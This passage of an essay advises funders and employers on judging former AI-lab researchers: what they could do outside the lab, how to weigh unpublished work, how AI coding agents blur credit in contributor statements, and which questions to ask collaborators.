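Chalnev could not, however, have applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 from outside Anthropic, because only the company can give people access to that model's internal state. This work depended partly on Anthropic's permission and computing power, which a researcher loses on leaving. A funder who wants to support a former lab employee should therefore ask which parts of their past work they could have done with an open model and a modest budget.

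The same engineer would also be much harder to replace at a non-profit with four staff than at a frontier lab where 30 people could run a training experiment.

### Unpublished work and work with AI agents

Many lab researchers have done important work that will never become a paper. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the better behaviour of recent Claude models partly to the methods they describe and partly to "more prosaic improvements" in training. They also warn that other organisations may have trouble reproducing their results because of details they haven't documented. The people who made those improvements and know those details may have little evidence of their work to show an outsider.

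An evaluator should treat a lack of papers as weak evidence. Suppose 60% of the researchers who did central work at a lab have no public record of it, compared with 70% of the other researchers there. If the evaluator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a candidate did central work, finding no record should lower that only to about 9%. But the evaluator shouldn't assume that secret work at a famous lab was important, since confidentiality also makes exaggeration hard to detect. Candidates can usually describe the kind of problem they worked on, the size of the team and one decision they made, without revealing results. The evaluator can also ask them to criticise a published paper or do a short paid trial project using open models. These tests show what a person can do now, though not what they did at the lab.

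AI agents also make the published record harder to interpret. *Using the Whole Slice* (Pazienza and El Bani, 2026) is about running AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein shapes, on Google's AI chips. Its contributor statement credits Pazienza with writing the benchmark scripts. According to a separate note on AI use, he had Claude write them, while he directed the study, made every decision and checked every result. The two accounts are compatible if "writing" includes directing an AI system. But an employer who read only the contributor statement might give him too much credit for programming and too little for managing an AI system.

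*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) credits Peter Kirgis and Andrew Schwartz with implementing the agents the study tested, and discloses that the team used AI coding assistants to develop them. So the number of lines or saved changes under a person's name no longer shows how much code that person could have written alone.

That may not matter for many jobs. Lambert expects AI agents to "push the humans up the org chart", so that researchers increasingly need the skills of running a laboratory. An evaluator could then look for evidence that the candidate chose a good question, noticed when an agent's result was wrong and knew which checks to run. Saved exchanges with the agent can show who proposed an idea, if the candidate can share them. Otherwise, the evaluator can ask the candidate to explain a piece of the code and predict the effect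 of changing one part.

### Questions for collaborators

Collaborators give more useful answers when the evaluator speaks to each of them separately and asks about particular events instead of general qualities. At least one should be someone the candidate didn't suggest, provided that contacting them won't reveal a confidential job application. The evaluator could ask:

- Which parts of the project did you see for yourself, and which did you hear about from others?
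- What had the team already achieved when this person joined, and what changed over the next few months?
- Which idea or decision in the finished work came from them? Had anyone suggested it before?
- When did they disagree with the rest of the team, and who turned out to be right?
- If they had left halfway through, who would have taken over, and what would have been worse or later?
- What did AI agents do, and can you remember a mistake of theirs that this person caught?
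- What important work did they do that the paper leaves out, as far as you are free to say?
- Did you help write the contributor statement, and is there anything in it you would change?
- Who on the team would describe this person's part differently from you, and why?
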